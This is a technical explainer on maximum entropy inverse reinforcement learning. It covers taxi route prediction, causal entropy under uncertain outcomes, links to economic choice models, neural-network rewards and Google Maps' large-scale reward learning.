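Ziebart and colleagues call this effect label bias, a term from research on conditional random fields, which are models that label sequences such as the words of a sentence. It can make the worst path the most probable. Suppose the two paths that separate late have a reward of −1 each and the path that splits off early has −1.2. The action-based model gives the early path a probability of 45 per cent and the other two 27.5 per cent each, while MaxEnt gives the early path 29 per cent and the others 35.5 per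 cent each. Under the action-based model, the early path is the most probable as long as its reward is less than log 2, about 0.69, below that of the others.

The action-based answer is sometimes better. If the two late paths differ only in which side of a car park they pass, a driver probably thinks of them as one route, so a split of 50, 25 and 25 is the better prediction. In that case, MaxEnt gives too much probability to whichever part of town the map divides most finely.

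### The drivers and their roads

Twenty-five Yellow Cab drivers carried GPS loggers for 12 weeks and drove more than 100,000 miles in over 3,000 hours. Their experience ranged from one month to 40 years, with a median of nine years. The researchers matched the GPS points to roads and cut the traces into about 13,000 trips wherever a cab stopped for long enough. Finding where trips end is harder for taxis than for other cars, since a cab letting out a passenger looks much like a cab at a long red light. The researchers discarded about 30 per cent of the trips as too short, too noisy or too cyclic. They used a fifth of the rest for training and the remaining 7,403 trips for testing.

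Each destination defines a slightly different decision process because the trip ends there, but all of them share one set of reward weights. The weights apply to 22 counts along a route: miles by road type, miles by speed category, miles by number of lanes, and turns by type, from straight on to hard left.

These features also make the costs ambiguous, because they count every mile three times, by road type, speed and number of lanes. Adding an amount to the cost per mile of every road type and subtracting it from that of every speed category leaves the cost of every route unchanged. We can therefore infer from trips how much more a mile of local road costs than a mile of interstate, other things being equal, but not how a mile's cost divides between its road type and its speed.

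Ziebart and colleagues express the learned costs in seconds, setting interstate driving at 65 miles per hour, or about 55 seconds per mile. They also learned a fixed cost of 1.4 seconds per road segment, which penalises routes made of many short roads. Rescaling to seconds makes the costs easy to read, but it removes the overall scale of the reward, which in this model indicates how consistently drivers choose lower-cost routes.

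Even the original scale has no simple interpretation here, because all 25 drivers share one set of weights. The model can't distinguish two drivers who consistently prefer different routes from one driver who switches between them. Disagreement about routes seems to be common. In a survey of 21 students for *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, no more than eight people preferred any one route between two familiar places, whatever the time of day or weather.

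### How well the model predicted routes

The test gave each model the start and end of a trip and compared its predicted route with the driver's. One measure is the average share of distance the two routes have in common. Another is the percentage of trips for which they share at least 90 per cent of the distance. A third, used only for models that assign probabilities, is the average log-probability of the drivers' routes.

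| Model | Distance matched | Trips matched at 90% | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Action-based, most likely path | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-based, cheapest path | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| MaxEnt | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

MaxEnt was best on every measure, and Ziebart and colleagues report the differences as significant at the 1 per cent level. But its lead over the action-based model was small, at 1.5 percentage points of distance and 2.6 points of trips, or about 190 of the 7,403 trips. Both models did much better than the fastest route, so most of the benefit came from learning road costs rather than from the choice between the two models.

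The two action-based rows use the same learned costs. The first predicts the most probable path under the model, which is subject to label bias, and the second predicts the lowest-cost path. The second does better by only 0.4 points on each measure, so label bias did little harm to the predictions themselves. In MaxEnt the most probable path is always the lowest-cost path, so MaxEnt's remaining lead over the second row, 1.0 and 2.2 points, comes entirely from better learned costs.

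The gap in log-probability looks larger. If the logarithms are natural, a difference of 1.06 means that MaxEnt gave a typical trip about 2.9 times as much probability. This number is less certain than the others because the paper's text describes it as an average over training trips, while the table caption describes it as an average over withheld trips. It's also unclear whether both models spread their probability over the same set of paths, which matters because a model that covers fewer paths can give each one more probability.

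Ziebart and colleagues maximised the probability of each demonstrated route within a fixed class of "reasonably good paths" rather than among all possible paths. This sped up training and excluded most loops. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) likens the approach to reranking a handful of candidate routes. The partition function was therefore an exact sum over a restricted set. The problem remains concave under this restriction, but the fitted costs depend on which alternatives are in the class. A bad road that no reasonable route uses has no influence on the fit, so the data provide little evidence of how much drivers would dislike it.

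*Navigate Like a Cabbie* added time of day, traffic reports and a separate cost for every road segment, and used 80 per cent of the trips for training instead of 20. The share of distance matched rose to 82.6 per cent and the share of trips matched to 61.0 per cent, while the fastest-route baseline stayed at about 72 and 44 per cent. Because the features and the amount of training data changed together, the improvement can't be credited to either alone. A separate test of predicting the next turn isolates the effect of context. The model predicted 91.0 per cent of turns correctly without context and 93.2 per cent with it, compared with 86.2 per cent for the best predictor based on how often drivers had made each turn before.

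### Guessing the destination

Having Z for any pair of places also allows the model to work backwards from a partial trip to its destination. If a driver has gone from A to B, Bayes' rule gives

P(destination | trip so far) ∝ P(destination) · Z(B → destination) / Z(A → destination).

The reward of the stretch already driven is the same for every destination, so it cancels. The ratio is high for destinations much closer to B than to A, and low for destinations the driver has moved away from.

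*Navigate Like a Cabbie* used this formula to predict the destinations of 1,881 withheld trips. The predictions were off by 6.7 km on average after a tenth of the trip and by 3.3 km after nine tenths. Predestination, an earlier system that assumes people head efficiently towards their goal across a grid, had errors of 7.7 and 3.7 km in its best versions. At 60 per cent of the trip, Predestination's error was slightly smaller, at 4.5 km against 4.7. Taxi drivers' destinations are hard to predict because the drivers go to many more places than most people do.

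### When the sum has no finite value

On a road network, loops can make Z infinite. Suppose three junctions form a triangle of two-way roads, each with reward −c, and each junction also has an exit to the destination with reward −1. By symmetry all three junctions have the same Z, which satisfies

Z = 0.368 + 2 exp(−c) · Z.

With c = 1, Z is 1.39, and the model gives a driver at any corner a 74 per cent chance of moving to another corner instead of leaving, because circling opens up many further routes. With c = 0.5, the sum over routes is infinite, yet solving the equation gives Z = −1.73. A sum of positive terms can't be negative, but a program that solves the equation directly would return this number without warning.

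In general, Z is finite if the largest eigenvalue of a matrix M is below 1, where the entries of M are exp(r) for every road between two places other than the destination. In the triangle this eigenvalue is 2 exp(−c), so c has to exceed log 2. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* proves that, for linear rewards, the weights that satisfy the condition form a convex set.

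Transport researchers call the same model recursive logit, and derive it from a traveller who adds random noise to the value of each option at a junction and chooses the option with the highest total. Oyama (2022), in *Capturing positive network attributes during the estimation of recursive logit models*, explains that the starting weights and the true weights may both satisfy the condition while some weights that the optimiser tries in between do not, which makes the estimation fail. Many studies tried to avoid this problem by including only unpleasant features, such as travel time, and adding a large penalty for U-turns. This does not guarantee that the condition holds, and it prevents researchers from studying what attracts people to a street.

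Oyama instead caps the number of moves in a trip. Each state records the traveller's location and the number of moves made so far, and the model includes only states from which the traveller can still reach the destination within the cap. The sum then has finitely many terms under any reward. With the cap, Oyama could estimate how much street greenery attracts pedestrians on a real network where the uncapped model failed. The cap also improved predictions by excluding long detours, but the researcher has to choose it, and the choice may affect the estimates. Tran, Mai and Hoang (2025), in *Constrained Recursive Logit for Route Choice Analysis*, extend the state in a similar way to exclude trips that miss a deadline or run out of energy. They prove that the resulting equations have a unique solution when every move uses a positive, discrete amount of the limited resource, such as time or energy.

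### Exact algorithms for the original model

Snoswell and colleagues found that the published 2008 algorithm, a 2010 revision and most online implementations compute only approximate gradients, and the original authors confirmed this. One source of error is that the steps above compute a single set of action probabilities and use it throughout the trip. This is correct for a trip to a known destination on predictable roads, once N is large enough for the sums to converge. But if trajectories have a maximum length and may end anywhere, the right probabilities depend on how many steps remain.

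For each state and time step, their exact algorithm computes the total weight of all partial trajectories that arrive there and the total weight of all continuations. The product, divided by Z, is the probability of being in that state at that step. Each demonstration length would normally need its own set of continuations, so the running time would grow with the square of the longest length. Snoswell and colleagues avoid this by adding an artificial state that the agent can enter at any time, without penalty, and never leaves. Padding the demonstrations with this state makes them all the same length, and the running time becomes linear in that length. On an 8 by 8 grid, the padded version was about 100 times faster.

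They compared the algorithms on FrozenLake, a small grid world where an agent slips on ice on its way to a goal. They measured how much value, under the true reward, an agent loses by acting optimally for the learned reward, summed over all starting states. With 50 demonstrations, the loss was 55.2 for the exact algorithm, 634.0 for the 2008 algorithm and 596.7 for the revision. FrozenLake is a hard test for the older methods because the ice makes outcomes random, and Ziebart and colleagues had offered only an approximation for that case.

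Snoswell and colleagues also fitted taxi trips from Porto, where the roads are predictable. The network had 292,604 segments, and training on 13,551 trips took about eight hours on a 24-core machine. The exact algorithm predicted routes best. The 2008 algorithm did much worse than choosing the shortest route and was comparable to a model with random weights. In Pittsburgh, however, the MaxEnt model had clearly beaten the fastest route. Part of the difference may come from the restriction to reasonably good paths, which the Pittsburgh experiment used but the published algorithm does not include. For trips with a known destination, the version in *Navigate Like a Cabbie* is safer to implement because it counts only routes that end there.

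## A risky shortcut: what changes when outcomes are uncertain

A driver who picks a route on a road network gets that route. In many other settings the trajectory also depends on chance, and the MaxEnt model needs a correction. Gleave and Toyer show why with a small decision problem, simplified from one in Ziebart's doctoral thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010).

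An agent in state s₀ has two actions. The safe action leads to s₁ and from there to s₂, which is worth 1. The shortcut goes straight to s₂ half the time and otherwise to s₃, which is worth −100. The agent collects the reward once, on arrival, and there is no discounting. The safe path returns 1, and the shortcut returns −49.5 on average.

### Paying for luck

The obvious way to add chance to the MaxEnt model is to multiply each trajectory's weight by P(τ), the product of the transition probabilities along it:

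p(τ) = P(τ) · exp(r(τ)) / Z, where Z = Σ P(τ) · exp(r(τ)).

Snoswell and colleagues' derivation, which keeps the trajectory distribution close to the environment's own transition probabilities, leads to the same formula. For the shortcut problem it gives these numbers:

| Trajectory | P(τ) | Return | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe path | 1 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.667 |
| Shortcut, lucky | 0.5 | 1 | 1.359 | 0.333 |
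| Shortcut, unlucky | 0.5 | −100 | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁴⁵ |

According to this trajectory model, the agent takes the shortcut a third of the time and practically never ends up in s₃. No agent can behave like that, because one that takes the shortcut on a third of trips would reach s₃ on a sixth of them. Its average reward would be −15.8 per trip, while the model's trajectories average 1.

*Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) describes the flaw as an agent who can ignore chance by accepting a penalty set by the logarithm of a transition's probability. Here the penalty for treating the win as guaranteed is log 2, about 0.69, however bad the losing outcome is, so changing −100 to −1,000,000 would leave the shortcut's probability at one third. A large enough reward also outweighs the penalty. If the lucky shortcut returned 6 instead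 of 1, the model would give it a probability of 98.7 per cent, although no policy can make it happen on more than half of trips. Gleave and Toyer's own version uses discounting, which shrinks the reward of the slower safe path and can make the shortcut the model's most likely choice.

### Optimising over policies only

The max-min form shows where the error enters. With transition probabilities included, the identity for log Z becomes

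log Z = max over q of { E_q[r] + H(q) + E_q[log P(τ)] }.

Here q ranges over all distributions over trajectories, including the one in the table, which needs a fair coin to land the right way every time. The remedy is to let q range only over distributions that some policy π can produce in this environment. Such a q is the product of P(τ) and the action probabilities, so the transition probabilities cancel:

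H(q) + E_q[log P(τ)] = E_π[ −Σ log π(a_t | s_t) ].

The right-hand side is the causal entropy of the policy, H_c(π). The inner problem is now to maximise E_π[r] + H_c(π), and the whole max-min problem becomes

max over r, min over π of { E_E[r] − E_π[r] − H_c(π) }.

If x is the probability of taking the shortcut, the agent in the example maximises (1 − x) · 1 + x · (−49.5) plus the entropy of the choice. The best x is about exp(−50.5), or 1.2 × 10⁻²². The maximum is 1.000, while the log Z of the trajectory model is 1.405. The difference of 0.405 is the KL divergence from the best policy's trajectory distribution to the model's, which no policy can produce.

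When outcomes are deterministic and the starting state is fixed, a policy can produce the maximising q, so the restriction has no effect and the two models agree.

### Entropy that the agent controls

Ziebart and colleagues took the idea of causal entropy from the theory of directed information, which deals with sequences that influence each other over time. Each action contributes its entropy given only what the agent knows when it acts. For a fixed starting state, the entropy of the whole trajectory splits into two parts:

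H(τ) = H_c(π) + Σ H(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t).

The second part is the entropy of the transitions. If an agent tosses a coin to choose between the safe path and the shortcut, the three trajectories have probabilities of one half, one quarter and one quarter, and their entropy is 1.04. The agent's own choice accounts for 0.69 of this and the shortcut's uncertain outcome for the other 0.35.

Gleave and Toyer warn that maximising the full trajectory entropy favours actions with uncertain outcomes. An action with four equally likely outcomes would get a bonus of log 4, making it four times as probable as a predictable action with the same expected value. In the shortcut problem, this bias matters much less than the trajectory model's other flaw, which is that q can also change the coin's odds. Maximising full trajectory entropy over policies alone would only double the shortcut's tiny probability,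 whereas letting q change the odds as well raises it to one third.

Ordinary conditional entropy makes the opposite error and understates the randomness of the agent's choices, because it conditions each action on the entire sequence of states, including later ones. In the example, the next state always reveals which action the agent took, so the conditional entropy is zero even for an agent that chooses by tossing a coin.

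Causal entropy also keeps Grünwald and Dawid's worst-case justification for maximum entropy. Ziebart and colleagues prove that the maximum causal entropy policy has the smallest worst-case log loss among forecasts that predict actions one at a time from what has happened so far. The worst case covers every policy with the right feature expectations, and the proof assumes the transition probabilities are known. They note that maximising joint or conditional entropy and then averaging over future states has no such guarantee.

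### Soft value iteration

To find the best policy, start from the last decision and work backwards. Let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. At each state the agent chooses action probabilities to maximise their average Q plus their entropy. This is the problem behind the identity for log Z, with a few actions in place of all the trajectories, so the maximum is the logarithm of a sum of exponentials:

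Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′),

V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a)), summed over the actions a,

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)).

Repeating these updates is called soft value iteration. When the roads are predictable, each action leads to only one next state, so the recursion reduces to the one for the taxi drivers.

The trajectory model has a similar recursion, but replaces the average of V(s′) with log Σ P(s′ | s, a) · exp(V(s′)). For the shortcut, this expression is 0.31, while the average is −49.5. By Jensen's inequality, it exceeds the average whenever the possible next values differ, so the trajectory model always overrates gambles. When the values differ only slightly, the excess is about half their variance. A standard deviation of 0.1 would therefore barely affect the predictions. If the values were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3, the excess would be 4.5,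 which would multiply the action's probability relative to an action with a certain outcome by about 90.

### The likelihood without Z

Under the causal model, the log-probability of a demonstration is the sum of Q(s_t, a_t) − V(s_t) over its steps, plus the log-probabilities of the transitions, which do not depend on the reward. Substituting for Q turns each step into

r(s_t, a_t) + E[V(s_{t+1}) | s_t, a_t] − V(s_t).

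Now average over the demonstrator's distribution. Its next states follow the same transition probabilities, so the average expected value of the next state equals the average value of the state that actually comes next. Each of these terms cancels against the −V of the following step, and only the first −V remains. Apart from a constant,

ℓ(r) = E_E[r] − V_soft(s₀),

where V_soft is the function V above. The soft value of the starting state has replaced log Z. (If the start is random, it is an average over starting states.) The gradient has the same form as before, E_E[∇r] − E_π[∇r], with the average now over the soft-optimal policy. For linear rewards the objective is still concave, because V_soft(s₀) is the maximum of a set of functions that are linear in the weights.

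Gleave and Toyer caution that the cancellation is only approximate for a finite sample. Suppose the only demonstration is a shortcut that happened to reach s₂. With rewards of 1 and −100, the formula gives a log-probability of 1 − 1 = 0, or a probability of 1, but the action's true log-probability is −50.5. In small samples it is safer to add up the actions' log-probabilities directly. Feature matching has a related problem, because no policy can match a sample that contains only lucky shortcuts. Ziebart and colleagues note that a match is possible if the demonstrator's expectations are calculated from the known transition probabilities rather than the outcomes that happened to occur.

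The choice of model also affects which rewards fit. Suppose an agent takes the shortcut on 1 per cent of trips and half of these end badly, so that 99 per cent of trips are safe, 0.5 per cent are lucky and 0.5 per cent are unlucky. Because lucky and unlucky trips are equally common, the trajectory model assigns them equal rewards. It fits the data perfectly by giving s₃ the same reward as s₂ and adding a reward of log 99, about 4.6, for passing through s₁.

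The causal model can fit with the same odd rewards, but it also allows the natural explanation, with rewards of 0 for s₁, 1 for s₂ and −8.2 for s₃. If the reward for s₁ is 0, the trajectory model can't give the safe path a probability above two thirds, however low the reward for s₃ is.

### Predicting pursuers, pilots and mechanics

Ziebart and colleagues compared the causal model with a trajectory-style model on a pursuit game. Three agents moved around a four-by-four grid, each with its own preferences about sharing a square with each of the others. A move succeeded with a probability between 0.2 and 1, depending on the agent. The data came from optimal policies with randomly chosen planning horizons, so neither model's assumptions about noise were exactly right. After training on five trajectories of 40 steps, the causal model consistently assigned higher probability to the agents' actions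 in a sixth. The test covered only six versions of the game, but chance had a large effect on the agents' moves. A trajectory-style agent whose moves succeed a fifth of the time would act as though it could guarantee success by giving up 1.6 units of reward.

Two other experiments in the paper compared the causal model only with other kinds of methods. In one, the researchers generated five imperfect demonstrations of a simulated helicopter hovering. The controller built from the causal model's reward did at least as well as the demonstrations on the true cost. Maximum margin planning did poorly because no reward made the noisy demonstrations optimal. In the other, the causal model predicted a simulated mechanic's tests and repairs from partial information about a broken car. It beat a model based on the frequency of past actions, even when that model had ten times as much data. These results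 support modelling the decision-maker as noisy but don't isolate the benefit of causal entropy.

### The same equations in economics

Econometricians arrived at the same recursion independently. Their dynamic discrete choice models describe people who make a series of choices with lasting consequences, such as workers choosing between jobs. In the standard version, which John Rust introduced in 1987, the agent first sees a random shock ε_a for every action, which the researcher never observes, and then takes the action with the highest Q(s, a) + ε_a.

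The usual assumption is that the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, also known as the type 1 extreme value distribution. Before any shift to make its mean zero, such a shock is below x with probability exp(−exp(−x)). Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, gives a short proof of what follows. The chance that every total Q(s, a) + ε_a is below x is a product of such terms, which simplifies to

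exp(−exp(−x) · Σ exp(Q(s, a))).

The value of the best option also follows a Gumbel distribution, shifted by log Σ exp(Q(s, a)), so if the shocks have mean zero, its expected value is exactly the soft value V(s). Action a is the best option with probability exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)), which is both the logit rule of economics and the soft-optimal policy.

Given the same reward, transitions and discount factor, the two models predict the same behaviour in every state, so we can't tell them apart from records of states and actions alone. Both fields usually fix the scale of the randomness at 1, as *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) notes. The recursive logit model of route choice is the special case in which each action leads to a known next state.

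But the two fields interpret the randomness differently. If a traveller has two equally good roads to work, the soft value is log 2, or about 0.69, higher than with only one. To an economist, one road suits the traveller better on any given day for reasons the researcher can't see, and 0.69 is the average gain from being able to choose it. In maximum causal entropy IRL, the 0.69 is a bonus for randomising, which Gleave and Toyer treat as a way to model mistakes. If the city closes one road, the traveller is worse off on the economist's view, but loses nothing if the randomness was only error.

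In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) find it unclear why people should care about the entropy of their own behaviour. One possible answer they mention, from Matějka and McKay, is that entropy measures the effort of learning about the options, but that model covers a single decision rather than a sequence. They also call two assumptions of the economic view restrictive, namely that shocks follow a Gumbel distribution and that they are independent over time. Researchers make these assumptions largely to keep the computation manageable. For example, a traveller with a sore knee will probably avoid the hilly road all week, but the standard model treats each morning's shock as unrelated to the last.

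The equivalence also gives another way to avoid repeated planning. Rust's original algorithm solves for the soft values again at each trial reward, as maximum causal entropy IRL does. Hotz and Miller instead estimated the action probabilities directly from the data. When the policy is fixed, the expected future features and shocks follow from linear equations. If the reward is linear in K features, the learner solves K + 1 such systems once and then fits the weights by an ordinary logit regression. However, errors in the estimated probabilities carry over into the reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Choice Probabilities* (2017) brought this approach to IRL.

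### Crowds, and methods that still assume certainty

Alkır, Saldı and colleagues (2026) apply causal entropy to large populations in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward*. In a mean-field game, each agent responds to the whole population's distribution across states, such as the share of computers infected with malware. They hold the demonstrated distribution fixed and look for the policy with the highest causal entropy that matches the demonstrators' features and keeps that distribution unchanged.

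Alkır and colleagues study agents that maximise average reward per step, so there is no discount factor to make soft value iteration converge. They instead subtract a part of the transition probabilities that is common to all states and actions. The remaining probabilities add to less than one, which has a similar effect to discounting. In simulations of malware and consumer choice, the learned policies closely matched the experts' policies. *Kernel Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games* (2025) covers the discounted case and allows rewards that are not linear in a fixed list of features.

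Many other methods keep the trajectory form. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) presents it for stochastic environments as well as deterministic ones. *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025) assumes that the demonstrator follows a maximum entropy policy, then writes the probability of a trajectory as its transition probabilities times exp(r(τ)) / Z. In general, this formula matches the policy's trajectory distribution only when outcomes are deterministic.

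Learning from samples does not by itself remove the error. A policy that acts in the real environment can't control random outcomes, so training it on reward plus action entropy solves the causal problem. The error returns if an algorithm uses the policy's trajectories to estimate Z. Suppose the policy chooses the safe path or the shortcut with equal probability, and the algorithm weights each trajectory by exp(r(τ)) divided by the probability of its actions. The weights average 4.08, which is the trajectory model's Z. The correct value for the causal model is exp(V_soft(s₀)), which is 2.72, and drawing more samples doesn't remove the difference.

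Gleave and Toyer explain that guided cost learning, which fits neural-network rewards with importance weights of this kind, is therefore sound only when outcomes are deterministic. Adversarial IRL, which trains a classifier to tell demonstrations from the policy's own behaviour, can be derived from the causal model. But it is guaranteed to recover the true reward up to a constant only if the dynamics are deterministic and the reward depends only on the state. Rawat and Rust observe that economic applications rarely meet these conditions.

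## Neural-network rewards with exact planning: grid worlds and Google Maps

The taxi study used a reward that was linear in 22 features of a route. The simplest way to make the reward nonlinear is to keep the planner and change only the function that computes the rewards. Soft value iteration and the forward pass take a list of rewards as input, and they work the same way whether a weighted sum or a neural network produced the list.

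### From visits to network weights

Suppose first that each state has its own free reward, r(s). Raising r(s) by a small amount raises a trajectory's total by that amount for every visit to s. The derivative of E_E[r] is therefore μ_E(s), the demonstrator's average number of visits to s, and the derivative of log Z is D(s), the model's expected number of visits:

∂ℓ/∂r(s) = μ_E(s) − D(s).

If a network with parameters ψ computes the rewards, the chain rule gives

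∂ℓ/∂ψ = Σ [μ_E(s) − D(s)] · ∂r_ψ(s)/∂ψ, summed over all states s.

The forward pass already computes D(s). Backpropagation treats the difference in visits as the error at the network's output and passes it back through the layers, without having to go through the planner.

The small road network from the taxi section shows how a nonlinear reward can use these differences. Here each road is a state, and the model is the best linear one, with θ = 1.06.

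| Road | Minutes | Driver's visits per trip | Model's visits | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home to work, direct | 1 | 0.700 | 0.682 | +0.018 |
| Home to B | 1 | 0.300 | 0.318 | −0.018 |
| B to work, short | 1 | 0.200 | 0.236 | −0.036 |
| B to work, long | 2 | 0.100 | 0.082 | +0.018 |

The differences, weighted by minutes, add to zero, so a linear reward can't improve. A network that takes the minutes as input can set the rewards for 1-minute and 2-minute roads independently. The differences for the three 1-minute roads add to −0.036, and the difference for the 2-minute road is +0.018, so gradient ascent lowers the 1-minute reward from −1.06 and raises the 2-minute reward from −2.12. It stops at −1.25 and −1.95, which reproduce the driver's shares of 70, 20 and 10 per cent exactly.

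### Learning a reward from coloured grids

Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner introduced this method in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In each round, their network computes a reward for every state, soft value iteration finds the policy, the forward pass counts expected visits, and backpropagation updates the weights. A penalty on large weights limits overfitting. The network is fully convolutional, meaning it turns a grid of features into a same-sized grid of rewards. For the main tests, it had two hidden layers and filters one cell wide, so it computed each cell's reward from that cell's features alone. Without the hidden layers and bias terms, the method reduces to linear MaxEnt IRL.

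The main competitor to neural-network rewards, *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2011), already used nonlinear rewards. It combined the MaxEnt likelihood with a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions that gives similar outputs to similar inputs. The method learns the rewards at a chosen set of points and how much each feature counts towards similarity, and it interpolates the rewards everywhere else. Each update inverts a matrix with one row per point, which takes time that grows with the cube of the number of points. A complicated reward needs many points, whereas the time needed to evaluate a network doesn't depend on how many demonstrations it has learned from.

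Levine and colleagues also designed a benchmark called Objectworld, a 32 by 32 grid with coloured objects scattered over it. The features of a cell are its distances to the nearest object of each colour. A cell within three steps of the first colour has a positive reward if it is also within two steps of the second colour, and a negative reward if it is not. All other cells have a reward of zero. No weighted sum of the distances can express this reward, because being near the first colour is good or bad depending on the distance to the second.

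The score is the expected value difference, the loss in true value that Snoswell and colleagues also measured on FrozenLake. With 16 or more demonstrations of eight steps each, the Gaussian process lost almost no value on the training grid or on new random grids, while linear MaxEnt did clearly worse. Levine and colleagues say they chose tests that would be hard for linear rewards, and they expect MaxEnt to do about as well where good linear features are known. The neural network needed more demonstrations than the Gaussian process to reach the same score on Objectworld, and it overfitted slightly more when Wulfmeier and colleagues added irrelevant colours.

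The network did better on a second benchmark, Binaryworld, which Wulfmeier and colleagues designed themselves. Every cell is randomly red or blue, and its features are the nine colours in the 3 by 3 block around it. The reward is positive if exactly four of the nine are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise. Repainting one cell can thus turn a good block into a bad one, while two good blocks can differ in eight of their nine cells. A Gaussian process that measures similarity by comparing the cells has things almost backwards. A network has an easy solution. If n is the number of blue cells and [x]₊ means x when x is positive and zero otherwise, then

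r = [n − 3]₊ − 3[n − 4]₊ + 3[n − 5]₊ − [n − 6]₊

gives 1 for n = 4, −1 for n = 5 and 0 for every other count. Each bracket is one rectified linear unit, the type of unit in the network's hidden layers, so four of them are enough.

With 128 demonstrations, the network recovered the reward accurately. The Gaussian process predicted the right rewards for some of the blocks in the demonstrations but the wrong ones for new blocks, so it needed far more data to cover all 512 possible blocks. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process* (Jin, Damianou and colleagues, 2015) later solved Binaryworld by stacking two Gaussian processes, the first of which learns new features for the second. This method did much better than a single Gaussian process on new grids. The paper didn't compare it with the neural network, but the result suggests that the single process failed because of the features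 it compared, and that Gaussian processes can learn such rewards.

Wulfmeier and colleagues also tried removing the hand-made features. The input to their five-layer network with 3 by 3 filters was only which object, if any, occupied each cell. With enough demonstrations, its scores approached the earlier ones, but they could not have exceeded them because the benchmarks define the true reward in terms of the hand-made features.

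The same method works on maps built from sensor data. Wulfmeier, Wang and Posner used it in *Watch This* (2016) to learn a cost function for driving on city streets. On data collected over a year, the learned function clearly outperformed the hand-designed one used on their research vehicles. *GoIRL* (2025) uses the method to predict how traffic will move. The destination is unknown in that task, so the network also has to predict where each trajectory ends.

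### Planning on the world's roads

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* applied IRL to a road network with 200 million states. The training data was 110 million trips by people using the app's navigation. Computing the gradient still requires solving a planning problem for each trip, and even the features of the whole network were too large to fit in fast memory.

They first divided the world into regions with separate reward parameters and trained these in parallel. Barnes (2023), in *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps*, explains that a region can't be smaller than a metropolitan area, because training has to consider all the reasonable routes between each trip's start and end. Within a region, they merged any road segment that has only one exit with the segment after it. They also split up junctions with unusually many exits, because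 these waste memory when every junction gets the same number of slots. Together these changes made training 2.7 times as fast and left route accuracy almost unchanged. Merging two segments adds their features, which is exact for a linear reward but only approximate for a neural network, because the network's output for the summed features generally differs from the sum of its outputs for each segment.

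They also changed the starting values for the backward pass. Originally, every state except the destination started at zero, and nonzero values took many rounds to reach distant roads. The new version starts each state at the weight of its single best path, which an ordinary shortest-path search finds with little compute. In the small network, home starts at 0.3465 instead of 0, much closer to its final value of 0.5082. The new starting values made training 16 per cent faster with no loss of accuracy.

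The largest algorithmic change was Receding Horizon Inverse Planning (RHIP), which applies the soft recursion to the first H choices and assumes that the traveller follows the best path after that, instead of summing over whole routes. With an unlimited horizon, RHIP is MaxEnt IRL. With H = 1, it values each road by its best continuation, as the action-based model in the taxi study did. With H = 0, it becomes maximum margin planning once the margin is added to the reward. In the small network, H = 1 gives the direct road a probability of 0.743 instead of 0.682, because it counts only the better of the two roads out of B.

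RHIP with a horizon of 10 gave the most accurate routes and trained 70 per cent faster than MaxEnt. It also removed the risk of an infinite sum, which had caused large spikes in the MaxEnt loss when rewards came close to zero. RHIP was only slightly more accurate than MaxEnt on driving routes, at 50.3 against 50.1 per cent (p = 0.051), so its main advantage is speed.

### What improved by 16 to 24 per cent

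The reported improvement of 16 to 24 per cent is a relative gain in the route match rate, the share of trips on which the highest-reward route is exactly the one the person took. The baseline was the route with the shortest predicted travel time after adding hand-tuned penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads. For driving worldwide, the match rate rose by 6.8 percentage points, from 42.8 to 49.6 per cent. The average overlap between suggested and actual routes rose less, from 69.1 to 72.1 per cent.

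The 24 per cent figure is for mopeds, scooters and other two-wheelers. Barnes describes both gains as global, but worldwide data existed only for driving, and the published results for two-wheelers come from a smaller test region of nine metropolitan areas. The researchers also compared different kinds of reward in that region. All the learned rewards below use RHIP.

| Reward | Parameters worldwide | Driving routes matched | Two-wheeler routes matched |
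|---|---|---|---|
| Travel time and hand-tuned penalties | – | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| Linear | 3,900 | 45.5% | 49.4% |
| Neural network | 144,000 | 46.3% | 50.0% |
| Separate reward for each road | 360 million | 49.3% | 54.1% |
| Network plus separate rewards | 360 million | 50.3% | 55.6% |

Most of the gain came from giving each road its own reward. For driving, this alone accounts for 6.5 of the 7.6 points between the first row and the last. A network added 0.7 points when it replaced the linear reward and 1.0 when it was added to the per-road rewards. Per-road rewards are still linear, with one yes-or-no feature per road, so nonlinearity contributed about a tenth to a seventh of the improvement. Nearly all of the 360 million parameters are per-road rewards, and the networks had only two hidden layers of 18 units.

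The network mattered much more for predicting probabilities. With separate road rewards alone, the average log loss on driving trips was 26.7, worse than the linear reward's 3.9, even though the best routes were better. Adding the network reduced the loss to 2.9. This difference matters when forecasting how traffic will divide between routes, but not when suggesting a single route.

The per-road rewards are also hard to read as preferences, because some of them correct errors in the map. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because it had a gate, and the baseline sent drivers on a long detour. The gate is almost never closed and people drove through, so training put a large positive correction on that segment. In Spokane, training put a large negative correction on a road that the map wrongly listed as drivable. Both corrections improve the routes, but per-road rewards can't transfer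 to a road with no demonstrations. Even the general preferences were partly local, since accuracy fell when the researchers tested one region's reward in another.

A learned policy would have to cover every destination separately. With learned rewards, Google computes and stores a number for each road in advance, then uses an ordinary graph search to answer each request. Barnes reports improvements in live experiments with users but gives no figures.

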